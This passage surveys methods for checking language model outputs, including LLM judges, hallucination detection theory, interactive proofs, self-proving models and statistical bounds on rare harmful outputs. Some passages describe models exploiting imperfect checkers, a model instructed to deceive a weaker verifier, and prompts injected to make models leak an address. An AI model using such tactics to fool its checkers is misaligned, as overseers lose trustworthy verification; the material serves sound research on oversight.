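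Later work suggests that a fallible check can be enough when the model is strong. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next. A system that solved one problem at a time and used the same model to accept or reject each answer got every answer right in all 70 chains. Without a check, the model got every answer right in 64 chains when it solved each chain in a single call, and in 65 when it worked step by step with the full history in the prompt. The checked system also used much shorter prompts, which may explain part of the improvement. And 70 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%. But the result fits the formula. If a model is right 95% of the time, even the 5% checker leaves only 0.3% of accepted answers wrong.

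The formula assumes that f depends only on the checker, but f also depends on where the wrong answers come from. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with feedback from an imperfect checker may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of solving the task. An error rate measured on ordinary mistakes may be far too low for such a model.

### Checking the same answer more than once

If one check is too weak, a system can run several on the same answer and accept it only if it passes all of them. Zhao and colleagues show that t checks multiply the odds that an accepted answer is wrong by (f/s)^t instead of f/s, if the checks' errors are independent. For the model that is right 1% of the time, a second 5% check would reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 83% to 20%, and a third would reduce it to 1.2%.

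Checks are independent here if, once we know an answer is wrong, the result of one check doesn't change the probability that the next will pass it. A judge, meaning a language model used as a checker, can easily violate this condition even if each call makes fresh random choices, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose the judge always passes 1% of wrong answers and passes each of the others with probability 4% per check. A single check still passes about 5% of wrong answers. But repeated checks filter out only the answers that the judge doesn't always pass, so for the same model the share of accepted answers that are wrong never falls below 50%.

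A majority vote of checks has a similar requirement. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, assumes that a single check accepts each right answer with probability at least 2/3 and each wrong answer with probability at most 1/3. As in the previous section's calculations, a majority of 83 independent checks of the same answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. The condition must hold for every answer, not just on average. If the checker accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over many independent checks will almost always accept it. Lu points out that a checker's repeated agreement with itself does not show that the condition holds, and that drawing new answers is a form of search that does not change the checker's reliability.

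Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, combine repeated answers with repeated checks. They consider tasks such as finding a particular word in a given text, where an answer is clearly right or wrong. A contextual hallucination is an answer that contradicts or ignores the text. Their method relies on several assumptions, some much safer than others:

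- **Independent answers.** They send each request in a fresh conversation and treat the answers as independent draws from a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for one prompt at a temperature above zero, if the server doesn't reuse stored answers. The chance that all N answers are wrong is then (1 − p)^N, but the method also needs p to be above zero.
- **Constant error rates for the judge.** They assume that the judge accepts every wrong answer to a task with the same probability, which must be below one half. If some wrong answers are more convincing than others, an average below one half is not enough.
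- **Independent votes by the judge.** They assume that repeated votes on an answer are independent once it is known to be right or wrong. Any variation in how convincing the wrong answers are breaks this assumption too.

Their experiment could not test the assumptions about the judge. They sampled 10,000 answers from a small Qwen model for each of three tasks, but replaced the judge with a program that had the right answer and flipped its verdict at random 25% of the time. The results matched the theory because the program's errors were independent by design.

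How much extra verdicts help depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time and each verdict is wrong 25% of the time. With one verdict, 44% of accepted answers are wrong. Rautenberg and Schippkus's largest panel also requires a majority of 17 further verdicts to accept the answer, which reduces the share to about 1% if the errors are independent. If the judge instead gives the same verdict on an answer every time, the share stays at 44%. Real judges are likely to fall in between. Kohli found that a panel of nine different models was equivalent to only about two independent votes because the models shared mistakes, and repeated calls to a single model share all of its blind spots.

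Their first guarantee for the judged method covers only the chance that the judge accepts none of the N answers. They count this as failure and prove that it becomes exponentially less likely as N grows, but they don't count accepting a wrong answer as failure. If the model almost never gets a task right, a judge that passes 25% of wrong answers will accept at least one of 17 answers more than 99% of the time, and nearly everything it accepts will be wrong. A separate theorem covers the chance of selecting a wrong answer and gives the same kind of formula as the one above.

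One suggestion for the simplest tasks is to ask the judge whether the answer is exactly a given word. A judge would rarely get this wrong, but writing the question requires already knowing the answer.

### Why a detector needs labelled errors

These calculations take the checker's error rates as given. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a program can learn to detect false outputs at all, and what kind of examples it needs. In the paper's mathematical model, every statement is true or false, and the set of true statements is one of a countable list of candidate sets. The detector is given the list but not told which set is correct.

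The detector receives an endless stream of true statements, in any order, in which each true statement eventually appears. It can also query whether a statement belongs to a particular candidate set and whether the language model can output it. After each statement in the stream, it must guess whether the model can output anything false. It succeeds if, after some finite time, all of its guesses are right.

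Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always succeed in this setting if and only if some program could identify the true candidate set from the same stream. This classical problem, called language identification, is impossible for many collections of candidate sets.

To see why, suppose the statements are the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown limit. The language model can output every number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 over and over. If only 1 is true, some of the model's outputs are false, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. The adversary then shows 2 repeatedly until the detector reports a hallucination again, then 3, and so on. The full stream contains every number, so it is also a valid stream for the case where all numbers are true. The model never hallucinates in that case,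 but the detector never stops raising false alarms.

Detection is possible for other collections, such as the one whose candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The detector can eventually identify the true set from the smallest number in the stream, and then test the model's outputs against that set. Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as an example where detection is impossible, but their theorem implies that it is possible.

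Labelled errors remove the obstacle for every collection. Suppose the stream eventually includes every statement, each labelled true or false. The detector can report a hallucination as soon as it receives a statement that is labelled false and that the model can output. If the model can output a false statement, that statement will eventually appear, and the detector will be right from then on. Otherwise, the detector will never report a hallucination. With true examples alone, it can't distinguish a false statement from a true one that hasn't appeared yet.

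The theorem concerns what is possible with unlimited time. It gives no error rate after a finite number of examples, and the detector cannot determine whether it has reached the point where its guesses are right. The theorem also concerns whether a model can produce any falsehood at all. A model sampled without a cut-off always can, because the softmax formula gives every text a nonzero probability. A practical checker has to judge individual answers, and it may have information that the theorem leaves out, such as a source document or a formal proof.

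Karbasi and colleagues see the result as support for training with expert feedback that marks errors explicitly. Testing a checker also requires labelled errors, because f, the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, can only be measured on wrong answers. A test made up of right answers measures only s, the rate at which it accepts right ones, so a checker that accepts everything would get a perfect score. The wrong answers should also come from the model that the checker will be used on, and from prompts of similar difficulty, because a checker that catches one model's obvious mistakes may miss more convincing mistakes from another.

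## Can a model that is usually right be made right on every input?

A model that is usually right can be made right on every input for some mathematical functions. Voting and retrying fail on an input that a program always gets wrong, because every run uses that same input. In the late 1980s, computer scientists began to develop a theory of untrusted programs. One of its methods runs the program on other, random inputs and works out the right answer from the results. This method needs a property that questions in ordinary prose lack, but another part of the theory, interactive proofs, applies to some tasks that language models perform.

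### Self-correction of a linear function

A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs x and y. An example is multiplying by 37 and keeping the last three digits, with all sums and differences also reduced to their last three digits. Suppose a program P computes such a function but is wrong on up to 1/8 of the inputs, and nobody knows which ones. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to compute f(x) anyway:

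1. Draw r at random, with every input equally likely.
2. Run P on x + r and on r.
3. Return P(x + r) − P(r).

If both runs are right, their difference equals f(x) by linearity. The input r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding a fixed x only shuffles the inputs. Each run is therefore wrong with probability at most 1/8, and the difference is wrong with probability at most 1/4. This holds for every x, including those that P always gets wrong. If we repeat this 56 times with fresh values of r and take the majority answer, the probability of error is at most e⁻⁷, or less than 0.1%, by Hoeffding's inequality.

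For example, suppose P multiplies by 37 modulo 1,000 and is wrong only on the inputs 0 to 124, which are 1/8 of the thousand possible inputs. Running P on 100 always gives a wrong answer. With r = 612, we instead run P on 712 and 612, which gives 344 and 644. The difference is −300, or 700 modulo 1,000, which matches the last three digits of 37 × 100 = 3,700. Only 225 of the 1,000 possible values of r result in running P on an input it gets wrong.

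Self-correction thus turns average accuracy over inputs into a guarantee for each input. For example, the first section's split model always fails on the same 10% of prompts. If its prompts were equally likely inputs to a linear function, self-correction would reduce its chance of error to below 0.1% on each prompt.

The method requires that P's output on each run not depend on earlier runs. Neither x + r nor r alone reveals anything about x, but a program that stores both can compute x and could be designed to fail on it. The error rate must also be averaged over all inputs with equal weight, and this proof requires it to be below 1/4.

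*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld pair the corrector with a tester that estimates whether P is accurate enough. The tester draws random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). If the equation fails for fewer than one pair in 16, P agrees with some linear function on at least 7/8 of inputs. That function may be the wrong one, since a program that always returns 0 passes every time. In the example above, the tester can rule out a wrong function by also checking that P(r + 1) − P(r) is usually 37.

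In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024) use self-correction to protect cryptographic devices against errors that an attacker may cause by disturbing a chip's voltage. They replace operations such as modular multiplication with randomized versions and take a majority vote of the results.

### Which questions can be rewritten as random ones

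Self-correction relies on random self-reducibility. A function f has this property if a known rule can compute f(x) from the values of f at a few other inputs, each uniformly random on its own. These inputs may depend on one another, as x + r and r do when r is uniformly random.

Polynomials have this property in arithmetic modulo a large enough prime. For a polynomial f of degree d, we run the program P on x + r, x + 2r and so on up to x + (d + 1)r. These points lie on a line through x. Along that line, f is a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable, so its values at d + 1 points determine it everywhere on the line, including at x. For degree 2, the rule is f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r). This takes three runs, so if P is wrong on at most 1/12 of inputs, each attempt fails with probability at most 1/4.

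For about 40 years, experts had to find such rules by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) automated the search with a system called Bitween, which evaluates a function at random related points, fits an equation to the values, and checks the equation with algebra software. Bitween found rules for 43 of 80 functions from science and machine learning when restricted to the inputs x + r, x − r, x·r, x and r. When the language model Claude Opus 4.1 could suggest other inputs and use Bitween's tools, it found rules for 64. Without those tools, it found rules for about 51.

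Bitween found the first known rule for the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is common in neural networks. The rule follows from treating σ(x) as a probability. Its odds are eˣ, so dividing the odds of σ(x + r) by the odds of σ(r) gives the odds of σ(x). Every method tested had difficulty with inverse trigonometric and logarithmic functions. Erata and colleagues note that failing to find a rule doesn't prove that none exists.

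Some of these rules would not support a self-corrector. The benchmark's functions take real numbers, which have no uniform distribution. Inputs came from the range −10 to 10, but x + r can fall outside it, where an error rate measured inside the range may not apply. One rule for the softmax function adds the same r to both inputs. This changes neither the result nor the difference between the inputs, so a program that errs whenever the inputs differ by 3 will also err on every rewritten version.

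Paraphrasing a question in prose has the same weakness. A model that misreads a clause when asked whether a contract is enforceable may well misread it however the question is worded. A random benchmark question would be of typical difficulty, but its answer would have no bearing on the contract. Self-correction needs a set of questions that are each random on their own and whose answers together determine the original answer. Algebra provides such questions for linear functions, but there is no known way to produce them for contracts, so self-correction can't currently turn a 90% average on a benchmark into a guarantee for each question.

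### Program checking

Where self-correction is impossible, it may still be possible to detect a wrong answer. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers for this. A checker accepts or rejects a program P's answer P(x) on an input x, and may run P on other inputs first. If P is right on every input, the checker accepts with high probability. If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability, whatever P does on other inputs. If P(x) is right but P is wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject. Freivalds' test is a simple checker that needs no further runs of P.

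Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism makes more use of P. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. If P answers that graphs G and H are isomorphic, the checker runs P more times to construct the relabelling, then checks directly that it turns one graph into the other.

If the program P answers that graphs G and H are not isomorphic, the checker flips a coin to choose G or H, relabels the chosen graph at random, and asks P whether the result is isomorphic to G. A correct program answers yes if the coin chose G and no if it chose H. But if G and H are isomorphic, the relabelled graph has the same distribution either way, so P's answer matches the coin only half the time. A wrong answer of "not isomorphic" therefore passes 20 rounds with probability about one in a million.

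### Interactive proofs and why soundness holds against any prover

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, extend this kind of questioning. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince an efficient, randomized verifier that a claim is true. The protocol has two guarantees:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, some honest prover can convince the verifier, either always or with high probability.
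- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small probability s.

Soundness holds against every prover because the proof makes no assumption about how the prover chooses its answers. In the graph example, the proof uses only the fact that the relabelled graph contains no information about the hidden coin. More computing power, deceptive training or knowledge of the verifier's program would not help a prover cheat, but it could cheat if it saw the coin flips, so the verifier must keep them secret.

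Interactive proofs also exist for many problems that don't involve graphs. Adi Shamir proved that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input has an interactive proof. But the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation.

### Models that prove their answers

A language model can act as the prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define a self-proving model by the probability β that it answers a random prompt and convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. This probability is an average over prompts, but for every prompt and every model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, its soundness error. The model therefore answers a random prompt correctly with probability at least β − s.

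They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. To prove that y is the greatest common divisor of a and b, the model supplies two integers u and v. The verifier checks that y divides both a and b and that ua + vb = y. Any common divisor of a and b also divides ua + vb, which equals y, so none is larger than y. For 84 and 30, the proof that the answer is 6 is u = −1 and v = 3, since −84 + 90 = 6. This verifier uses no random choices and never accepts a wrong answer.

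Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Right answer | Right answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs, with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

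The last model is right slightly less often than the first, but its user can tell which answers to rely on. The verifier accepts the answer on 96% of pairs and rejects it on the other 4%, although more than half of the rejected answers are right. If users switch to harder pairs, the share of answers it accepts may fall to zero, but every accepted answer will still be right.

The definition also covers prompts with many right answers, since the verifier only has to confirm that the answer is one of them. The difficulty is writing the verifier. Amit and colleagues wrote theirs for greatest common divisors by hand, and no one has a comparable verifier for whether a condolence letter is suitable. Their methods also train a separate model for each task. The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, although greatest common divisors don't require a model, because a fast classical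 algorithm produces both the answer and the proof.

### When the verifier is also learned

If nobody can write a verifier, it may be possible to train one. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) model the prover and verifier as players in a game, where the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then plays its best response. They prove that if each player's loss depends on the worst input, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid proof systems. But a real verifier learns from a finite set of labelled examples, usually by reducing its average loss. Hammond and Adam-Day show that a low average loss is enough to control the worst case only under extra conditions, which do not always hold.

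The experiments tested several protocols on two tasks. The graph isomorphism task used 10,000 random graphs with about ten points each. A verifier that could question a single prover over several rounds learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, even when its network was too weak to do so alone. A protocol in which only the prover sent a message brought no improvement, because the verifier could not choose a point to ask about.

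For the second task, GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. Training with the two best protocols raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran the verifier ten times on each test case and counted the cases it got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number. That measure is closer to soundness than average accuracy, but it covers only the sampled cases and the provers used in the test. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the method should not be "understood as guaranteeing safety".

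*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a stronger goal, which keeps part of soundness, for verifiers that read a problem and a step-by-step solution. For most problems from a given distribution, the verifier must accept no false solutions, though it may reject some correct ones. On those problems, a prover can't find a false solution that passes, however many it tries. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't give this protection, because a prover can pick the most convincing of its false solutions. The guarantee doesn't cover every problem, so someone who can choose the problem may choose one of the exceptions.

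### When the verifier is a person

People can also act as verifiers, but they make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt the theory to a person who questions a language model about a fixed claim. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c. The check is certain to catch the error only if the person performs it correctly and it is one that exposes the error, so a false claim passes with probability at most

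1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by the upper bound on a false claim's chance of passing that check, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. If the claim is false, the score does not grow on average. By an extension of Markov's inequality that covers the whole review, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. A reviewer who accepts at 20 therefore accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, however the model adapts its answers.

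More checks never harm a true claim if the verifier is perfect, but a human verifier can make a mistake on each one. In one example, Zhang and colleagues assume that a reviewer multiplies two matrices correctly 93.8% of the time and performs a single Freivalds check correctly about 99.1% of the time, and that the model responds adequately to 99% of the checks. A reviewer who does the full multiplication could then accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. With five Freivalds checks, this limit falls to 3.3%, and the reviewer still accepts a right product at least 91.1% of the time.

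At the same reliability per check, five is the only number of checks guaranteed to accept a wrong product less than 5% of the time and a right one more than 90% of the time. With 20 checks, the lower bound on the chance of accepting a right product falls to 69%, partly because a single failed check ends the review. A rule that accepts if at least 16 of 20 checks pass would accept a wrong product less than 0.7% of the time and reject a right one less than 0.01% of the time. This requires the same bounds to hold in every round, which they may not if reviewers tire.

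Random checks also help less when an error is confined to one place. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If one requirement fails, checking one requirement at random finds the failure only 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, accepting the schedule at the 5% level takes more than 300 passed checks, over three times as many as checking every requirement once. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because at least half of its random vectors expose even a single wrong entry.

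The bound c must hold whatever the model does, including when it gives accurate information in a form that is hard to check. An average success rate among reviewers would not establish this, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure human reliability. They tested a language model as the verifier, but it followed no prescribed checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of these answers. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

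These rates apply to only two ways of deceiving the verifier, but soundness would have to cover every way. The rates also depend on the questions. When Sonnet tried to correctly answer 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without a change but only 25% of the right ones.

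## How many samples show that a bad output is rare?

Most language model outputs come with no proof and no exact checker, so people usually show that bad outputs are rare by sampling many outputs and finding few bad ones. About three million samples with no bad outputs are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of bad outputs is below one in a million. This holds only if the samples are independent and come from the same population as later uses, and if someone recognizes every bad output.

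### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n independent outputs, each of which is bad with the same unknown probability p, and finds x bad ones. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

sum over k from 0 to x of C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n outputs. Whatever the true rate is, the bound falls below it in at most 5% of tests.

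With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much weaker bound because it allows for as much variation as a fair coin would produce.

| Samples, all clean | Exact bound | Hoeffding bound | Possible failures per day at a million uses (exact bound) |
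|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.07% | 1 |

If all 3,000 sampled outputs are clean, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of bad outputs is 0.10%, which would still allow a thousand a day in a system that produces a million. One failure in 3,000 raises the bound to 0.16%, and five raise it to 0.35%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which splits the chance of error equally between the upper and lower bounds. After n clean samples, its upper bound is about 3.7/n at 95% confidence and 5.3/n at the paper's 99%.

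Good models can easily fail such a test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% target, has a 26% chance of producing at least one failure in 3,000 samples. Repeating the test until a run has no failures doesn't solve this, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each test. A tester who runs the test 14 times on that model is more likely than not to get at least one pass.

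The bound also applies only to the settings tested. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt and found no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 but four at 1.0. When no sampled output is harmful, the lower end of the interval is zero, so the samples can't show that a harmful output is possible. The next section covers bounds that use the model's own token probabilities instead.

### One prompt or a population of prompts

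If every sample answers the same prompt, the bound covers only that prompt, and the chance of a bad output can be much higher for a reworded version. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 28%.

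If every sample answers a new prompt drawn at random, the bound covers the average failure rate over the population of prompts. Some prompts could still produce a bad output every time, as long as they are rare enough. In its 2026 guidance on AI evaluation, the US standards agency NIST makes a related distinction between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions.

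Sampling each prompt many times does not make up for testing few prompts. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts, samples each 100 times, and finds no failures. If 3% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, all 100 prompts will come from the safe group about 5% of the time. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Treating the samples as 10,000 independent trials would give a bound of 0.03%, which is a hundred times too low.

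If each sample from a prompt fails with probability q, all m samples are clean with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, which is at most 1 − q. Averaged over prompts, this is at most 1 − μ, where μ is the average failure rate. The chance that all N prompts come out clean is therefore at most (1 − μ)ᴺ, however large m is. Without further assumptions, the guarantee depends only on the number of prompts, so a tester who wants to estimate the average rate should use all 10,000 samples on different prompts.

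When failures occur, the tester can estimate how strongly they cluster by prompt. As with the effective number of votes in a panel, the effective number of answers is the total divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. At ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 answers are equivalent to 917 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, which is a factor of 3.3 here.

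The loss can be large in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. Prompts can also form groups, as when a tester writes many from one template. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error for this case. It includes the products of the scores' deviations from the overall mean within each group, so a group whose scores always agree counts as one observation.

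*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting an effective sample size into the exact binomial formula is only an approximation, and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies between prompts. It also describes a developer's model card that reports failures on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts with failures is 0.33% to 3.09%. The card does not give the share of the 1,640 responses that failed, which is the rate that matters most to users because they receive individual responses. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, between 4 and 20 responses failed.

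### Certificates for a stated prompt distribution

A certificate over prompts needs a population that the tester can sample from. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining one. The tester lists the parts of a scenario as points in a graph, links those that belong together, and gives each a weight. On each run, the program draws some parts at random, builds a prompt from them, sends it to the model and records whether the response meets a stated condition. After a fixed number of runs, it calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval.

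In a test of conversations, the points are harmful questions, and links join questions with similar meanings. Each run is one conversation in which the program draws a path of three linked questions and asks them in turn. The run counts as safe only if all three answers are safe. Answers within a conversation can depend on one another, but the runs must be independent. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require every outside tool to start afresh on each run, without stored responses, and to behave the same way throughout the test.

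They also tested models that read images, using a driving simulator. The program decides whether to put a barrier in the road, so it knows the right answer without needing a judge. With 200 scenes per test, they got these 95% intervals for the share of questions that Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly:

| Question | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 78–88% | 3–10% |
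| Is it necessary to stop? | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The model gave its most likely answer each time, so the probability is over the simulated scenes, not the model's random draws.

In the first test in rain, a right turn was always possible, so every wrong answer was a refusal to turn. In the published example, the model advises against turning because of poor visibility. Chaudhary and colleagues call this result a critical safety failure, but the certificate reliably shows only that the model gives the wrong answer in these scenes, not that it would cause an accident. And 200 scenes are too few to establish that any failure is rare, since even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate.

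Their privacy test shows that a certificate is also specific to the sampling settings. They added random instructions to prompts from a set of company emails to try to make two small models reveal an address. With one answer per prompt at the default settings, the interval for the chance of no leak was 94–99% for both models. When they counted every output the models could generate, using bounds from token probabilities on 50 prompts per test, the interval for Qwen3-4B averaged 52–76%.

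### When the judge makes mistakes

People can't read three million outputs, so a judge usually counts the failures. Let r be the true failure rate, d the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and a the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. Then

observed rate = dr + a(1 − r) = a + (d − a)r,

and solving for the true rate gives r = (observed rate − a)/(d − a).

Suppose the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 1% of good ones. If no answers are bad, it flags 1.00% of all answers. If 0.01% are bad, it flags 1.01%, and if 0.1% are bad, it flags 1.09%. In a million answers with a failure rate of 0.01%, the judge flags 90 bad answers and about 10,000 good ones.

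The formula can correct for false alarms only if a is known very precisely. Even with an exact value for a, the tester needs about 50,000 judged answers before the gap between 1.00% and 1.09% reaches two standard errors. If the tester estimates a from 1,000 good answers checked by people, the standard error of that estimate is 0.31 percentage points, more than three times the gap.

False alarms also complicate Angell and colleagues' count of how many harmful requests ever get a harmful answer. When Phi-4 gave its most likely answer to each of 313 requests, the judge flagged the answer as harmful for 1.0% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, the judge flagged at least one answer for 27.1% of them. Some of the increase must be real if the judge is reasonably accurate. But a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests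 whose 10,000 answers were all harmless.

Asking the same judge again helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings. For rare failures, it is better to have people check every answer the judge flags. In a test of 3,000 good answers, the judge would flag about 30. If people find no bad answers among them, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/n on dr, the rate of failures that the judge catches. Dividing by d, the share of failures it catches, gives a bound on r of 3/(nd). This is 0.11% if the judge catches 90% of failures and 0.2% if it catches half. The tester still needs labelled examples of the failure to estimate d.

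Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. They want to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit L, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a model that is at or above it. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate d and a from answers that both people and the judge have labelled, n₁ of them bad and n₀ good.
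2. Convert the limit into the rate that the judge would report, L′ = a + (d − a)L.
3. Certify the model if the judge flags a smaller share of N new answers than L′ − 1.645·√(L′(1 − L′)/N + L²d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − L)²a(1 − a)/n₀).

The three terms under the root are the variances from sampling the new answers, estimating d, and estimating a.

The last two terms can dominate. One of Feng and colleagues' simulations used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%. Suppose the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. Under the formula, a model with a true failure rate of about 19% then has a 50% chance of certification. With the 100 human labels alone, that failure rate is about 18%, so the 10,000 judge labels add little. If d and a were known exactly, it would be about 24%. Feng and colleagues call this loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap".

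In tests on two sets of online comments and a set of chatbot answers labelled for safety, the method kept the false certification rate near the 5% target. It certified more good models than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but not when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference, which uses judge labels to reduce the variance of an estimate based on human labels, usually did better. No practical method matched the results possible when the judge's error rates were known.

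The method is much less suited to rare failures. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when judge labels improve on human labels alone. If a judge catches 90% of failures, and the failure rate and the limit are both close to 0.1%, its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.07% to meet this condition.

The 5% guarantee also weakens when bad answers are rare, because the theorem allows an additional error that shrinks with the square root of each sample size, including n₁, the number of bad answers that people have labelled. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a thousand human labels would include about one bad answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as an alternative.

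### Forecasting beyond the size of the test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate risks too rare to appear in a test of practical size. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a bad output, instead of recording whether it did. Even a test with no failures can then show that some prompts were more likely to fail than others.

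Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is the prompt's probability of producing a bad output. The score rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score increases at the high end. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the rarer prompts expected in a larger deployment.

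For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a bad-output probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. As prompts become ten times rarer, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A persistent user could then trigger a bad output whose risk looked negligible in the test.

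In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of the requests about a substance to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This understates the chance of a harmful answer, because a model could give the same information in many other ways.

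The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude) on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

A smaller experiment came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But they included only substances for which none of 100 sampled requests had a 50% or higher chance of producing an answer with a key term, and the largest set had 10,000 requests.

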